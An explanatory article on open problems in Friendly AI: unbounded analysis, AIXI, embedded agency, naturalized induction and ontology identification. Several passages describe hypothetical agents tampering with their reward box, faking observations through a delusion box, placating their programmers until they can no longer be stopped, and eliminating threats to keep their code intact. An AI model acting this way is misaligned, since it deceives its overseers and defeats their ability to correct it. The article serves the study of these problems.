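# Open problems in Friendly AI that unlimited computing power would not solve

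## What it means for a problem to survive unlimited computing power

Friendly AI is an AI, possibly smarter than people, whose actions are reliably good for them. The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing in the early 2000s; most researchers now say "aligned AI". Designing such a system raises many open problems. For some, a programmer could write a program that gives the right answer, but no real computer would ever finish running it. For others, nobody knows how to write the program, so more computing power would not help.

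Since about 2012, a small group of mathematicians and computer scientists, many of them at or around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has worked on problems that unlimited computing power would not solve. They ask how an agent should model a world that contains it, how to state its goal, when it can trust a more capable successor, and how it could accept correction from people. An unbounded solution is a fully specified program that would solve a problem on a computer of unlimited size and speed, and the search for such programs is called unbounded analysis. Nobody intends to run these programs. Researchers try to write them to find out whether anybody understands the problem well enough to do so.

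### Chess from Poe to Deep Blue

The standard illustration is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about Maelzel's Chess-Player, a figure seated at a cabinet of wheels that seemed to play chess by itself. Poe correctly concluded that the cabinet hid a person, but partly because he believed that no machine could play chess. The essay, which Pollin (1997) reprints with notes in *April 1836 (Texts)*, compares the figure with Charles Babbage's calculating machine. Poe argued that gears can carry out a calculation because each step follows inevitably from the one before, but that "no one move in chess necessarily follows upon any one other". Even if the machine's own moves were fixed, he thought, the opponent's free choices would keep upsetting them.

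Poe was right that a chess position does not determine the next move, but he wrongly supposed that a machine would have to derive that move the way it derives a sum. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) describes a procedure that searches every possible game. From the current position, the machine lists every legal move, then every reply to each, and so on to the end of every game. Because the list includes every reply, it covers whatever the opponent freely chooses, which Poe thought no machine could do. The list is finite because fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move make a draw. The machine marks each final position +1 if White has won, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black has won. It then works backwards, giving each position with White to move the highest mark among the positions one move on, and each position with Black to move the lowest. Once the marks reach the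 current position, White plays any move that leads to the highest mark.

Shannon mentioned Poe's essay but objected to a different step in it. Poe had assumed that a machine that always wins is as easy to build as one that sometimes wins, so he took the Chess-Player's occasional defeats as evidence that a human was controlling it.

The full search is impossible in practice. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a move and a reply can be combined in roughly 1,000 ways, and a 40-move game allows 10^120 lines of play. He calculated that choosing the first move would take over 10^90 years at one line per microsecond, though the division actually gives about 10^106. Shannon therefore turned to an approximation, in which the program looks only a few moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches with a rough formula: 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a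 bishop or knight, and 1 for a pawn, with adjustments for mobility and weak pawns. It then works backwards exactly as before. In Shannon's small example, White has three moves, and Black's best replies leave White with +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first.

A machine of this general type first beat a world champion 47 years later. In May 1997, Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 while evaluating 200 million positions per second, according to IBM's company history *Deep Blue*. Even now nobody has run Shannon's full search. In September 2026, Elon Musk was still predicting that chess "will be fully solved one day" (Dornbusch, 2026, *Elon Musk affirme que les échecs seront « entièrement résolus »*). In game theory, solving a game means establishing mathematically how it ends under perfect play. Chess has therefore had an unbounded solution since 1950, but there is still no practical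 way to solve it.

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argues that trees and backtracking do not by themselves yield a usable chess program, but that without them it would be hard to justify confidence in any chess heuristic. Poe lacked those concepts, and a faster Babbage engine would not have supplied them. The two MIRI researchers concede that application has often come before theory in other fields, and they argue for putting theory first only where a mistake could cost lives.

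### Why the chess recipe does not carry over

An agent, in this literature, is any system that chooses actions in the light of what it observes. A utility function U assigns a number to each outcome, higher for better. Since an agent is usually unsure what an action will lead to, it weighs each outcome by its probability. The expected utility of an action a is

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o),

where the sum runs over all outcomes o, and P(o | a) is the probability of o if the agent does a.

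Soares and Fallenstein point out that calculating EU for each action and taking the highest is not a full specification of an agent, even with unlimited computing power. In chess, the rules determine the legal moves, the position that follows each move, and what counts as a win. An agent in the physical world has no such rules, so its designers must supply them. They have to specify which possible worlds the sum covers, what P(o | a) means when the agent is a deterministic program that will in fact take some other action, and how U identifies things like "flourishing humans" in a model that may describe only particles. Each of these is a separate problem that more computing power would not solve.

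Chess also has no move that alters the player, whereas a program on physical hardware can create a successor by rewriting its own code (self-modification) or building a new agent. Soares and Fallenstein think people will probably build a system that creates or becomes a superintelligent system, rather than specify one directly. The outcome would depend on how well the first system reasons about its successor.

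Some tasks harder than chess have unbounded solutions. Nate Soares gave an example in a 2015 post for MIRI, in which an indestructible box shows a picture, asks questions about it, and grades the answers. A brute-force program could treat every possible program, up to some length, as a guess about how the box works. It would discard the guesses that conflict with the grades so far, then give the answer with the highest expected score under the remaining guesses, weighted by simplicity. This is roughly a bounded version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's formal model of an ideal agent. The solution works only if the program can't tamper with the box, because it searches for high scores by any route. If its actions could reach the box, the best plan it found would very likely be to open the box and fix the score at the maximum.

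### Where the list of problems came from

Luke Muehlhauser, hired as an intern at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) in April 2011, first proposed a public list of open problems that year. In *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"* (2012), Muehlhauser complained that people persuaded of the subject's importance kept asking for the technical research agenda, and that the institute had not explained much of it. Muehlhauser thought some of the agenda should stay secret, like the DNA of a synthetic virus. The part Muehlhauser considered safe to publish included a version of Solomonoff induction (an idealised method of learning from data) for an agent that is part of the world it learns about, ways to derive a utility function from realistic models of human choice, and economic models of self-improving systems. Muehlhauser budgeted two months of Yudkowsky's time, 150 hours of Muehlhauser's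 own and $40,000 for other contributors.

Also in 2012, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell criticised the institute for neglecting "tool AI", software that, like Google Maps, shows its user a plan and leaves people to carry it out. Yudkowsky replied that such a tool would still need a model of the world and some way of finding the user within it, so its designers would face many of the same problems. In the discussion that followed, he described one of these problems in the terms that later became standard: how to specify, given unlimited computing power, a program that pursues a goal about the outside world rather than its own inputs.

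The promised document had still not appeared in October 2013, when Yudkowsky planned to describe the open problems "as quickly as possible", perhaps in a first draft on Facebook, according to Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). Soares and Fallenstein's agenda came out the following year and covered six topics: realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty (uncertainty about what follows from facts one already knows), reasoning about smarter successors, tolerance of the designers' errors, and the specification of values. It no longer included the economics of self-improvement. They chose problems that mathematicians could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, that bore on alignment in particular, and that people could not safely hand over to an AI.

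Soares's 2015 post proposed choosing problems by asking what researchers would still be unable to solve even if "the challenge were far simpler". One simplification is to assume a computer the size of Jupiter, and another is to replace human values with a trivial goal, such as making as much diamond as possible. If a problem remains hard after both, the difficulty must come from a missing idea.

On this view, testing alone will not expose such a gap, and both the agenda and the post use the same experiment to show why. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator on a real circuit board. The search instead produced a radio that used the board's tracks as an aerial and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a virtual board with only the features that seemed relevant would never have revealed this. The experiment shows that a search can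 exploit features missing from its designers' model. It is weaker evidence that formal theory is the remedy, since the theory would also need a model of the board.

### Three meanings of "unlimited"

The phrase "unlimited computing power" covers at least three different machines, and a problem that one of them solves may defeat another.

The weakest kind of unlimited computing power is an ordinary computer that is finite but as large and fast as one likes. It can solve chess and answer any other question that a program can settle in a finite number of steps.

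A halting oracle is stronger: it is an imaginary device that decides whether any ordinary program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no ordinary computer can do this for all programs. An oracle would let us settle many mathematical questions by writing a program that stops only if it finds a counterexample to some claim about whole numbers, and then asking the oracle whether the program stops. Idealised learners that treat every possible program as a hypothesis need something of this sort, because some of those programs run for ever without producing the next prediction.

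The most ambitious machine would answer every question about machines like itself. An agent would seem to need it in order to predict a world that contains the agent, or a rival with an identical computer. No deterministic version can exist, and the proof is short. Suppose a machine M correctly predicts the output of any program, including programs that consult M. Now write a program D that works as follows:

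1. D asks M whether D will output 1.
2. If M answers yes, D outputs 0.
3. If M answers no, D outputs 1.

D can put the question to M about itself because a standard technique lets a program contain a complete description of its own text. If M answers yes, D outputs 0, and if M answers no, D outputs 1. Either answer is wrong, so M does not exist.

This is a diagonal argument, like Turing's, and it doesn't depend on speed or memory. Giving a predictor more power doesn't help if the program it has to predict gets the same power. A halting oracle avoids the argument only because the programs it is applied to can't consult it. Programs that can consult it have their own halting problem, which the oracle can't decide. A stronger oracle could decide that problem, but not the halting problem for programs that consult the stronger oracle, and so on without end.

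This argument assumes that M is deterministic. If M can answer at random, and answers yes half the time, then D outputs 1 half the time, and the prediction "D outputs 1 with probability one half" is true. Reflective oracles, which are idealised devices for agents that must reason about other agents as powerful as themselves, use this kind of randomness.

### Two false solutions

One weakness of unbounded analysis is that nobody can run the programs, so nobody sees them fail. Two mistakes are common.

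Assuming unlimited computing power can remove the hard part of a problem. Suppose an agent must decide whether to build a successor. With unlimited computing power, it could simulate the successor exactly, work out everything the successor would do in every situation, and approve it if the results were good. This program is well defined, but the agent must be larger than the successor to simulate it, so it can only approve successors weaker than itself. The original problem was how an agent could safely build something smarter. The approach also fails when the successor is merely faster, because the agent would have to do all of the successor's thinking in advance to check it.

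Soares and Fallenstein argue that if a parent could check what its successor would do in all scenarios, it would already know the successor's actions, and the successor would not be smarter in any way. They call this the "Vingean principle", a name from a 2013 paper by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who named it after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. In practice, any proposed solution must let an agent trust a smarter successor without predicting its particular actions. People can do this in simple cases. Deep Blue's engineers could not have foreseen its moves against Kasparov, or they could have played at that level themselves, but they had good grounds to expect strong play because they knew the goal of its search. Such trust is harder to establish in the cases that matter. Soares and Fallenstein contrast checking that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement, which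 present verification techniques could do, with checking an artificial general who must run a whole war and will think of strategies that nobody listed.

The other mistake is to name the hard part of a problem without saying how to compute it. A chess theorist before Shannon might have defined the best move as the one with the greatest "ideal goodness", written G for that quantity, and proved theorems about players who know G. The work would look rigorous, but nobody could program G because the definition doesn't specify what to compute. Shannon's values of +1, 0 and −1 represent much the same idea, but they come with a procedure that computes them.

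Undefined terms are harder to spot in writing about agents. Suppose a theorist has a sound formula for an agent sealed off from its environment, and wants to extend it to an agent that can damage its own hardware. Adding a term R, defined as "the expected utility of whatever the agent's actions do to its own processor", leaves the entire problem unsolved, because the formula gives no way to calculate R. Karnofsky's sketch of a tool AI had the same gap. It was a short loop that went through all possible actions, predicted the outcome of each, scored it with a utility function built from the user's request, and reported the best. The loop is trivial to write, but Yudkowsky objected that nobody knew how to build the predictor or the utility function, and that reporting a plan so that its user truly understands it is not simple either.

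## An agent that is part of the world it models

Karnofsky's loop lacked a predictor and a utility function, and theorists have come much closer to specifying the predictor. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a procedure that learns to predict any computable world, and in 2000 Marcus Hutter used it to define an ideal agent, AIXI. Both are fully specified given a strong enough oracle, but both assume that the agent and the world are separate, connected only by a data channel.

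### Prediction and action across a boundary

Solomonoff's problem is a guessing game, and Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, sets out its rules. Each turn the environment emits one bit, and the predictor gives a probability that the next bit will be 1. The environment may be any computer program that prints bits. A program of n bits gets a weight of 2^(−n), so a hypothesis loses half its weight for every extra bit it takes to write down. Solomonoff induction then runs as follows:

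1. Start with every program, weighted in this way.
2. After each bit arrives, discard the programs that did not print it.
3. Predict a 1 with a probability equal to the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs printing 1 next.

Suppose the bits so far are 0101 and only two programs remain: a 10-bit program that repeats 01 forever, and a 14-bit program that prints 0101 and then only 1s. The shorter program has 2^4 = 16 times the weight, so the predictor assigns probability 16/17 to the next bit being 0. In the real procedure, infinitely many programs remain. Solomonoff proved that the predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever a computable process generates the bits, and Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) builds on that proof.

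AIXI adds actions and rewards. In cycle k the agent outputs an action aₖ and receives a percept, which consists of an observation oₖ and a numerical reward rₖ. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the rule for choosing the action, which in slightly simplified notation is

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The symbols in round brackets after each operator show what it ranges over. The formula is easiest to read from the right:

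- Each q is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs percepts. The last sum covers every q that, when fed the actions a₁…aₘ, outputs exactly o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. A program of length ℓ(q) counts for 2^(−ℓ(q)), as in Solomonoff induction, and programs that contradict the agent's past percepts drop out.
- The square bracket adds up the rewards from the present cycle to the horizon m, the last cycle the agent considers.
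- Each Σ(or) weighs the percepts that might come next, and each max picks the best action in reply to what has come before.
- The argmax returns the action that starts the best plan.

This is Shannon's backward search, except that a weighted list of all programs replaces the known rules of chess and an average over percepts replaces the opponent's best reply.

AIXI gets the highest possible score on an exactly defined measure of intelligence, which Shane Legg and Hutter proposed as universal. The measure adds up the total reward an agent collects in each computable environment, giving more weight to simpler environments. Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) concludes that the theory "reduces the conceptual problems to pure computational questions". If that were true of agents in the physical world, most of the problems in this field would be gone.

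AIXI has some defects even on its own terms. Soares describes a button that costs 1 point when pressed, pays 10 points h steps later, and takes away 100 on the step after that. An AIXI that looks h steps ahead doesn't foresee the loss, so it presses the button indefinitely. Jan Leike and Hutter explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that AIXI also learns to predict the value of its own actions correctly, but generally not the value of actions it doesn't take, which is a serious limitation when some of those untried actions are fatal.

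### The anvil

In practice, a physical computer has to evaluate the formula, and the agent's actions can affect that computer. Such an agent is embedded, meaning that the world it acts in runs its computation and can change it. *Anvil Problem* quotes Yudkowsky's illustration that AIXI and its bounded version, AIXItl, "will at some point drop an anvil on their own heads" out of curiosity.

Suppose a robot runs AIXI, and one of its actions would drop an anvil on its own processor. The formula treats this action like any other and checks what each surviving program outputs next. Some programs continue to output the usual images, some output a black screen and zero reward forever, and some halt. None of them represents the destruction of the machine that evaluates the formula, because every hypothesis is a program that turns actions into percepts. The formula also takes a max at every later step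 up to m, as if the same calculation would still be choosing actions. *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) considers whether a program that halts could represent death, and answers that halting is closer to a prediction that everything ends, including AIXI, than to a prediction that the world continues without AIXI.

Lesser damage causes the same problem. If a blow made the processor choose badly from then on, no hypothesis could represent this. At most, a hypothesis could represent a world that corrupts the agent's good choices after the agent makes them.

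Hutter suggests having a person watch AIXI during training and lower its reward as soon as it starts to lift the anvil, since punishment after the blow would come too late. *The Problem with AIXI* objects that this changes AIXI's behaviour but leaves it falsely certain that damage to its body could never corrupt its memories. Such training protects the agent against the dangers its trainers foresee and similar ones.

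A commenter on Bensinger's essay made a better case for AIXI. If it ran on several machines that were in different cities and shared their data, then when one broke, AIXI would find that it could no longer see or act in that city, and it could extrapolate to the loss of all the machines. Another commenter replied that AIXI could not treat the machines as itself rather than as useful allies, but admitted they could not show that this was irrational. Bensinger conceded in the same discussion that the criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI began without a conception of death and eventually developed one. *Anvil Problem* also mentions a possible repair that redefines what AIXI does after a history containing actions it would not have chosen. The agent works out what it would have done and compares this with what its body did. It can then learn from harmless tampering that physical interference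 spoils its actions.

Yudkowsky's claim that AIXI "will" drop the anvil is therefore stronger than the argument supports. The formula does not force AIXI to drop it, but AIXI could learn to avoid doing so only from indirect evidence it gathers while it survives.

In some cases the agent cannot rely on such indirect evidence, because the danger comes from its own computation. In Soares's "Heating Up" game, an agent faces a box of ten prizes. One action takes a single prize. Another cracks the box open and takes all ten, but only after a very large amount of computation, and the box destroys its contents if it detects too much heat from the agent's processor. The reward therefore depends on how the agent arrives at its action as well as on which action it takes. AIXI's hypotheses receive only the action as input, so they cannot represent the heat produced in choosing it.

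### Why AIXI is missing from its own list

A world that contains AIXI is also too hard to compute for AIXI to consider. Every hypothesis on the list is an ordinary program, and no ordinary program can compute AIXI. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) notes that calculating AIXI's choices exactly may require an oracle one level stronger than a halting oracle. The true world contains AIXI, so it is not on the list, and Solomonoff's convergence theorem no longer applies because it assumes that the true world is on the list.

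Limiting the agent's computation doesn't help. Soares considers a Solomonoff inductor that examines only programs shorter than l bits and runs each for at most t steps per turn. Running all of them takes the inductor more than t steps per turn, so simulating any world that contains it does too. The inductor therefore excludes all such worlds and "would assign zero probability to its own existence". Raising t also makes the inductor slower, so it always needs more than t steps per turn.

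An embedded agent therefore has to reason about a world it cannot simulate. People do this constantly with rough models, so the task is possible. The difficulty is defining good reasoning of this kind, as Solomonoff did for a predictor outside the world.

### The questions of naturalized induction

Researchers call this the problem of naturalized induction. Soares and Fallenstein pose it as a request for a problem statement, since nobody has yet written down what a solution would have to achieve. Three things are missing:

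- **Which worlds contain a given algorithm?** Most programs do not contain the agent, so it makes little sense to test the agent on them. But a simulation of particles contains an algorithm only under some way of reading the particles as data. With a loose enough reading almost any large computation contains almost any algorithm, and a strict one may overlook the same agent on a different chip. The list must also include the real world, whose physics may not be what present theories describe.
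- **What simplicity prior applies to those worlds?** Program length served for Solomonoff. Soares thinks that a simplicity measure over "possible realities" may be much harder to define.
- **How should one score the agent?** Solomonoff's predictor can only predict. An embedded agent can build new sensors, or make its surroundings duller and so easier to predict, and it is unclear whether either should raise its score.

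One proposed answer is infra-Bayesian physicalism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel. In the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (AXRP, 2022), Kosoy explains that the underlying theory is for learners that cannot assume the true environment is among their hypotheses. The agent's hypotheses leave parts of the world unspecified, and it plans for the worst case they allow. Other researchers have stayed closer to AIXI and studied how much of it still works when the agent is part of the world it models.

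### An AIXI that predicts its own actions

The most direct repair is to stop treating actions as special. Wyeth (2025) had looked for a solid formal proof that AIXI cannot work as an embedded agent and found none, though many people had assumed that this repair would fail. Wyeth and Hutter therefore studied a variant they call joint AIXI.

Ordinary AIXI's hypotheses take actions as given and predict only percepts. Joint AIXI applies Solomonoff induction to the whole record a₁e₁a₂e₂…, where e stands for a percept, so every hypothesis has to predict the actions too. To evaluate an action, joint AIXI adds it to the record and asks what percept comes next. At that moment hypothesis i has a weight proportional to

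wᵢ · νᵢ(a₁e₁ … aₜ),

where wᵢ is its starting weight and νᵢ is the probability it gave to everything in the record, including the action under consideration.

An action thus becomes evidence about the world. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. Under the first, the agent goes left with probability 0.9, and going left earns 1 point. Under the second, the agent goes left with probability 0.1, and going left earns nothing. Ordinary AIXI would value going left at 0.5. Joint AIXI first updates on going left, which raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 0.9, so it values the action at 0.9. Philosophers call this evidential decision theory, in which an agent judges an action by what taking it would indicate as well as what it would cause.

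Joint AIXI picks its actions by maximising, not by drawing them from its own predictions. The process that produces the actions is harder to compute than any hypothesis on the list, so the usual guarantees do not apply to it. Wyeth and Hutter therefore assume the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

In Wyeth and Hutter's test world, the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same digit as its reward. Using a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane, they show that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's predictor gives to the correct rewards shrinks to zero as the record grows. For ordinary AIXI, this probability never falls below a fixed positive number, because the rule that the reward copies the action is on its list with a fixed starting weight and never makes a mistake. Joint AIXI can therefore fail to learn a pattern that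 a person would notice within a few turns.

The adversary succeeds because the copying rule accounts for only half of the record. The rule can compete only as part of a hypothesis that also predicts the actions, and no hypothesis on the list does. Each new action shifts weight towards the hypotheses that happened to match it. The adversary can keep choosing actions that match hypotheses that then print nothing more, so the predictor keeps giving substantial probability to the record ending.

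A small correction fixes this particular failure. Solomonoff's weights can add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability that no further symbol arrives. Dividing each prediction by the total for all possible next symbols removes the shortfall. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the corrected predictor gives the right percept a probability that approaches 1 in every deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions, provided the interaction never ends. They doubt that the result extends to environments that involve chance, but that question is open.

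Whether the negative result ever matters in practice is also an open question, because the harmful sequences cannot be computable and nobody knows whether joint AIXI, choosing for itself, would produce one. Wyeth and Hutter also describe a mixture that turns each hypothesis into an ordinary environment before combining them. It gives every series of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that ordinary AIXI's mixture does, which rules out the failure on the copying world. It does this by weighting hypotheses only on the percepts, so past actions no longer count as evidence.

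### Self-AIXI

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) describes another way to predict actions. Its agent, Self-AIXI, keeps a weighted list of environments and a separate one of policies, meaning rules for how it might behave. It considers each possible next action, predicts how it would behave afterwards, and takes the action with the highest expected reward, instead of planning to the horizon. Its model of itself improves as it sees more of its own choices. In the paper's experiments, a computable approximation of Self-AIXI beat a comparable approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

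Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI, given two assumptions. The first is that Self-AIXI's list of policies includes its own policy, which is hard to arrange because that policy depends on the list. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), by Wyeth, Hutter and two colleagues, supplies a suitable list using reflective oracles. The second is that Self-AIXI's choices would not be much further from optimal after actions it avoids than after actions it takes. Catt and colleagues only conjectured this.

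Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, call such assumptions unjustified and remove the second. Their version of Self-AIXI takes a random action with a small fixed probability, so it keeps testing actions it does not favour, and they prove that it ends up within a small margin of the best possible performance. They still have to assume that the agent's policy is on the list.

This repair suits an agent behind a boundary much better than an embedded one. If an agent can always drop the anvil and has a fixed chance of acting at random, it will eventually drop it. Catt and colleagues had avoided the stronger standards of long-run optimality partly for this reason, citing a proof that agents that meet them "die with certainty".

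Self-AIXI also keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, so it can't use what it learns about one to update the other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) drops that separation to study agents that meet others like themselves. Neither version of self-prediction covers the agent's hardware. Even a Self-AIXI that perfectly predicts its next thousand actions has no hypothesis in which an anvil destroys its hardware and stops it from acting.

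### Agents that the environment computes

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, completely remove the boundary between agent and environment. They begin by moving the agent's code and memory into the environment, which can then rewrite them, while an outside machine still runs the code. This step alone means that no agent can be best in every environment. For any agent, there is an environment that detects its code and always gives it a reward of 0, while giving every other agent 1.

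They then let the environment do the computing as well. The agent becomes a region of the world with contents πₜ at time t, and its value is

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ(πₜ) ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)].

Here ρ gives the probability of the region's next contents, u is the utility of its history so far, and γₜ sets how much each moment counts. Unlike AIXI's formula, this one contains no max, and it treats the agent's later choices as physical events that ρ predicts. The only maximisation happens outside the formula, when the programmers choose the initial contents π₁, of at most l bits, to make V as large as possible.

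The anvil is no longer a puzzle in this framework, because the sum over histories includes those in which the agent dies. Orseau and Ring give the example of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The agent is a square of cells containing a pattern they call its heart. Utility is 1 for every time step that the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Patterns that move in from outside can destroy the heart, and the best starting square is the one whose heart lasts longest on average.

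The drawback is that ρ must already contain the programmers' beliefs about the whole universe, including how the universe runs the agent's code, and Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ". Soares objects that the framework therefore sheds little light on naturalized induction, which asks how to arrive at such beliefs. Wyeth and Hutter think that the framework captures every problem of embeddedness but assumes so little that it may not be a useful theory of intelligence.

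Orseau and Ring also say that their framework avoids the problem of self-reference, because it scores each starting program by its results and lets the program reason about itself in whatever way works best. Anyone who tries to write the highest-scoring program still faces this problem. In one model based on formal logic, Fallenstein and Soares found that naive designs can postpone an important task forever. MIRI announced this result in *New paper* (2014). The programmers also have to supply u, which now scores states of the world instead of a reward signal.

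## Stating a goal about the world instead of about inputs

A utility function over states of the world is hard to write even when the goal is trivial. The standard test case is the diamond maximizer, a program that would turn as much matter as possible into diamond if it ran on a planet-sized computer. *Diamond maximizer*, an article on the website Arbital, defines a carbon atom as any nucleus with six protons. The utility of a history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend covalently bound to exactly four other carbon atoms.

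This goal leaves out everything that makes human values hard to define, yet an early draft of the entry still got it wrong. The revision history on the forum LessWrong shows that the draft specified bonds to three other carbon atoms, which is the structure of graphite rather than diamond.

Researchers often simplify the task further by assuming that the computer sits outside the physical world it acts on and that there are no other agents like it. Nothing in that world can then damage the computer, and the remaining difficulty is mainly how to state the goal.

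### Where the program cannot be written

Soares's 2015 post for MIRI divides an agent's work into three steps: model the world, predict what each plan would lead to, and rank the results. With unlimited computing power, a programmer could use AIXI's method for the first two, since the hypotheses consistent with the agent's observations predict what its sensors would report under each plan.

To rank the predicted futures, the utility function must measure how much diamond each one contains, and the programmer does not know how to specify that measurement. Each surviving hypothesis is a program that outputs the right bits. Its memory might contain an atom-by-atom map of the world, but nothing in it is labelled "carbon", and no general rule finds the carbon in an arbitrary program. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* gives an extreme case. The best predictor might simulate a large universe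 in which a civilisation evolves, and get that civilisation to predict the bits. To count diamonds, the utility function would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilisation, and extract the amount of diamond from its members' thoughts.

AIXI avoids this difficulty because it only has to compare the rewards that its hypotheses predict, however they arrive at them.

### Why a reward signal is no substitute

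An agent that maximises its inputs does best by controlling them. Suppose the diamond program got its reward from a person who watches it work, or from software that recognises diamonds on a webcam. In the webcam case, holding up a picture of a diamond would be much easier than making one. Soares and Fallenstein expect the agents that score highest on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence to seize their own observation channel. They argue that punishing such attempts would only teach the agent to placate its programmers until they could no longer stop it.

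*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies this with an imaginary device called the delusion box. The box sits between the world and the agent's sensors, and the agent can program it to replace each observation with whatever output the agent chooses. At first it passes everything through unchanged. Every action consists of a program for the box and an ordinary action in the world beyond it.

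Take an agent that maximises a reward between 0 and 1, and let P be the probability it assigns to having such a box. If it sets the box to output a reward of 1 forever, it can expect more than P · 1 per step. If it leaves the box alone, it can expect at most

P · r̄ + (1 − P) · 1,

where r̄ is the average reward it expects without using the box, and the second term generously assumes perfect reward in worlds that have no box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the threshold is two thirds.

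A goal-seeking agent has reason to use the box even sooner if its goal is a condition on its observations. Ring and Orseau halve the value of success for every step the agent takes to reach it. If the agent could fake the required observations in 3 steps but would need 10 to produce them without faking, it uses the box once P exceeds 2^(3−10), or 1/128. An agent rewarded for correct predictions also uses the box, to feed itself a sequence that is easy to predict.

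The fourth agent Ring and Orseau consider seeks knowledge, and its utility rises as it rules out hypotheses about its environment. It does not keep using the box, because it learns nothing about the outside world from output it programmed itself. They conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. It does not solve the diamond problem, though, since it would take a diamond apart as readily as make one if it learned more that way. They call these results "statements" backed by "arguments", and not all of them have full proofs.

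An agent that has seized its reward can still be harmful. In the second half of Ring and Orseau's paper, the environment can also rewrite the agent's code. An agent with a permanent source of maximum reward can then lose it only if something changes its code. In a simplified case, they argue, the best reward-maximiser behaves exactly like an agent that aims only to keep its code intact. They suggest that the goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe place to use the box, and might hide, negotiate or eliminate threats.

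All four utility functions depend only on the agent's history of actions and observations. Bill Hibbard's reply, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, proposes defining utility on the agent's model of the world instead. ("Wireheading" means an agent stimulating its own reward, and is named after experiments with electrodes in rats' brains.) If the model includes the box, the agent can predict that programming the box would leave the number of diamonds unchanged. This requires an accurate model, but Hibbard points out that an inaccurate one causes simpler disasters anyway, such as trying to dry one's hair with a pistol. Even with an accurate model, the diamond program's utility function still has to identify the diamonds in it.

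### Finding the goal in the model

An ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model, such as atoms or quantum fields. Soares and Fallenstein define the ontology identification problem as the questions of how to locate a goal's ontology within a given world-model and which kinds of world-model make this possible. Arbital gives two reasons this is hard. If the goal is about diamonds, for example, the programmers may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, and even if they do, they may not know how the agent's model represents them.

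One remedy is to allow only hypotheses that a programmer can read. Arbital describes a hypothetical version of AIXI whose hypotheses are all universes of classical atoms. Each atom is represented by a type number, such as 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms bound to it. A programmer can easily write a utility function that counts the carbon atoms whose lists contain exactly four other carbon atoms.

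Suppose the programmers knew only the physics of 1900, so all the agent's hypotheses describe universes made of classical atoms. The simplest hypothesis that fits the results of quantum experiments would then be a classical universe containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's webcam. The agent would try to make diamond in the imaginary universe outside that computer, and it is hard to guess what it would do in ours as a result. Present-day programmers could start from quantum fields, but physicists have known about those for less than a century and may yet find something more fundamental.

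A compromise is to write hypotheses in a language that can express any computable world but marks out objects, causes and categories. The program could search each hypothesis for something that fits a description of diamond, with atoms made of six of one kind of particle and six of another, each bound to four similar atoms in a tetrahedron. It would repeat the search whenever the model changed. This could fail if the simplest hypothesis in the new language simulated another program, because the diamonds would be hidden inside that program. According to Arbital, there was also no known formal account of the models people use, which treat an aeroplane as a thing with wings for some purposes and as a mass of atoms for others.

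### De Blanc's corridor

When an agent replaces its model of the world, its goal may no longer refer to anything. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis and proposes a way to translate the goal into the new model.

De Blanc's agent has an old model and a new one, each with a finite number of states, and its sensors and possible actions are the same in both. The method looks for a mapping φ from each new state to a probability distribution over old states, and a second mapping in the other direction. With a good pair of mappings, either model can closely reproduce the other's predictions. To test a pair, the method translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, translates the result back, and compares it with the new model's direct prediction. It also compares the sensor readings that the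 two models predict. The method searches for the pair with the smallest total discrepancy. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states that φ maps it to, weighted by their probabilities.

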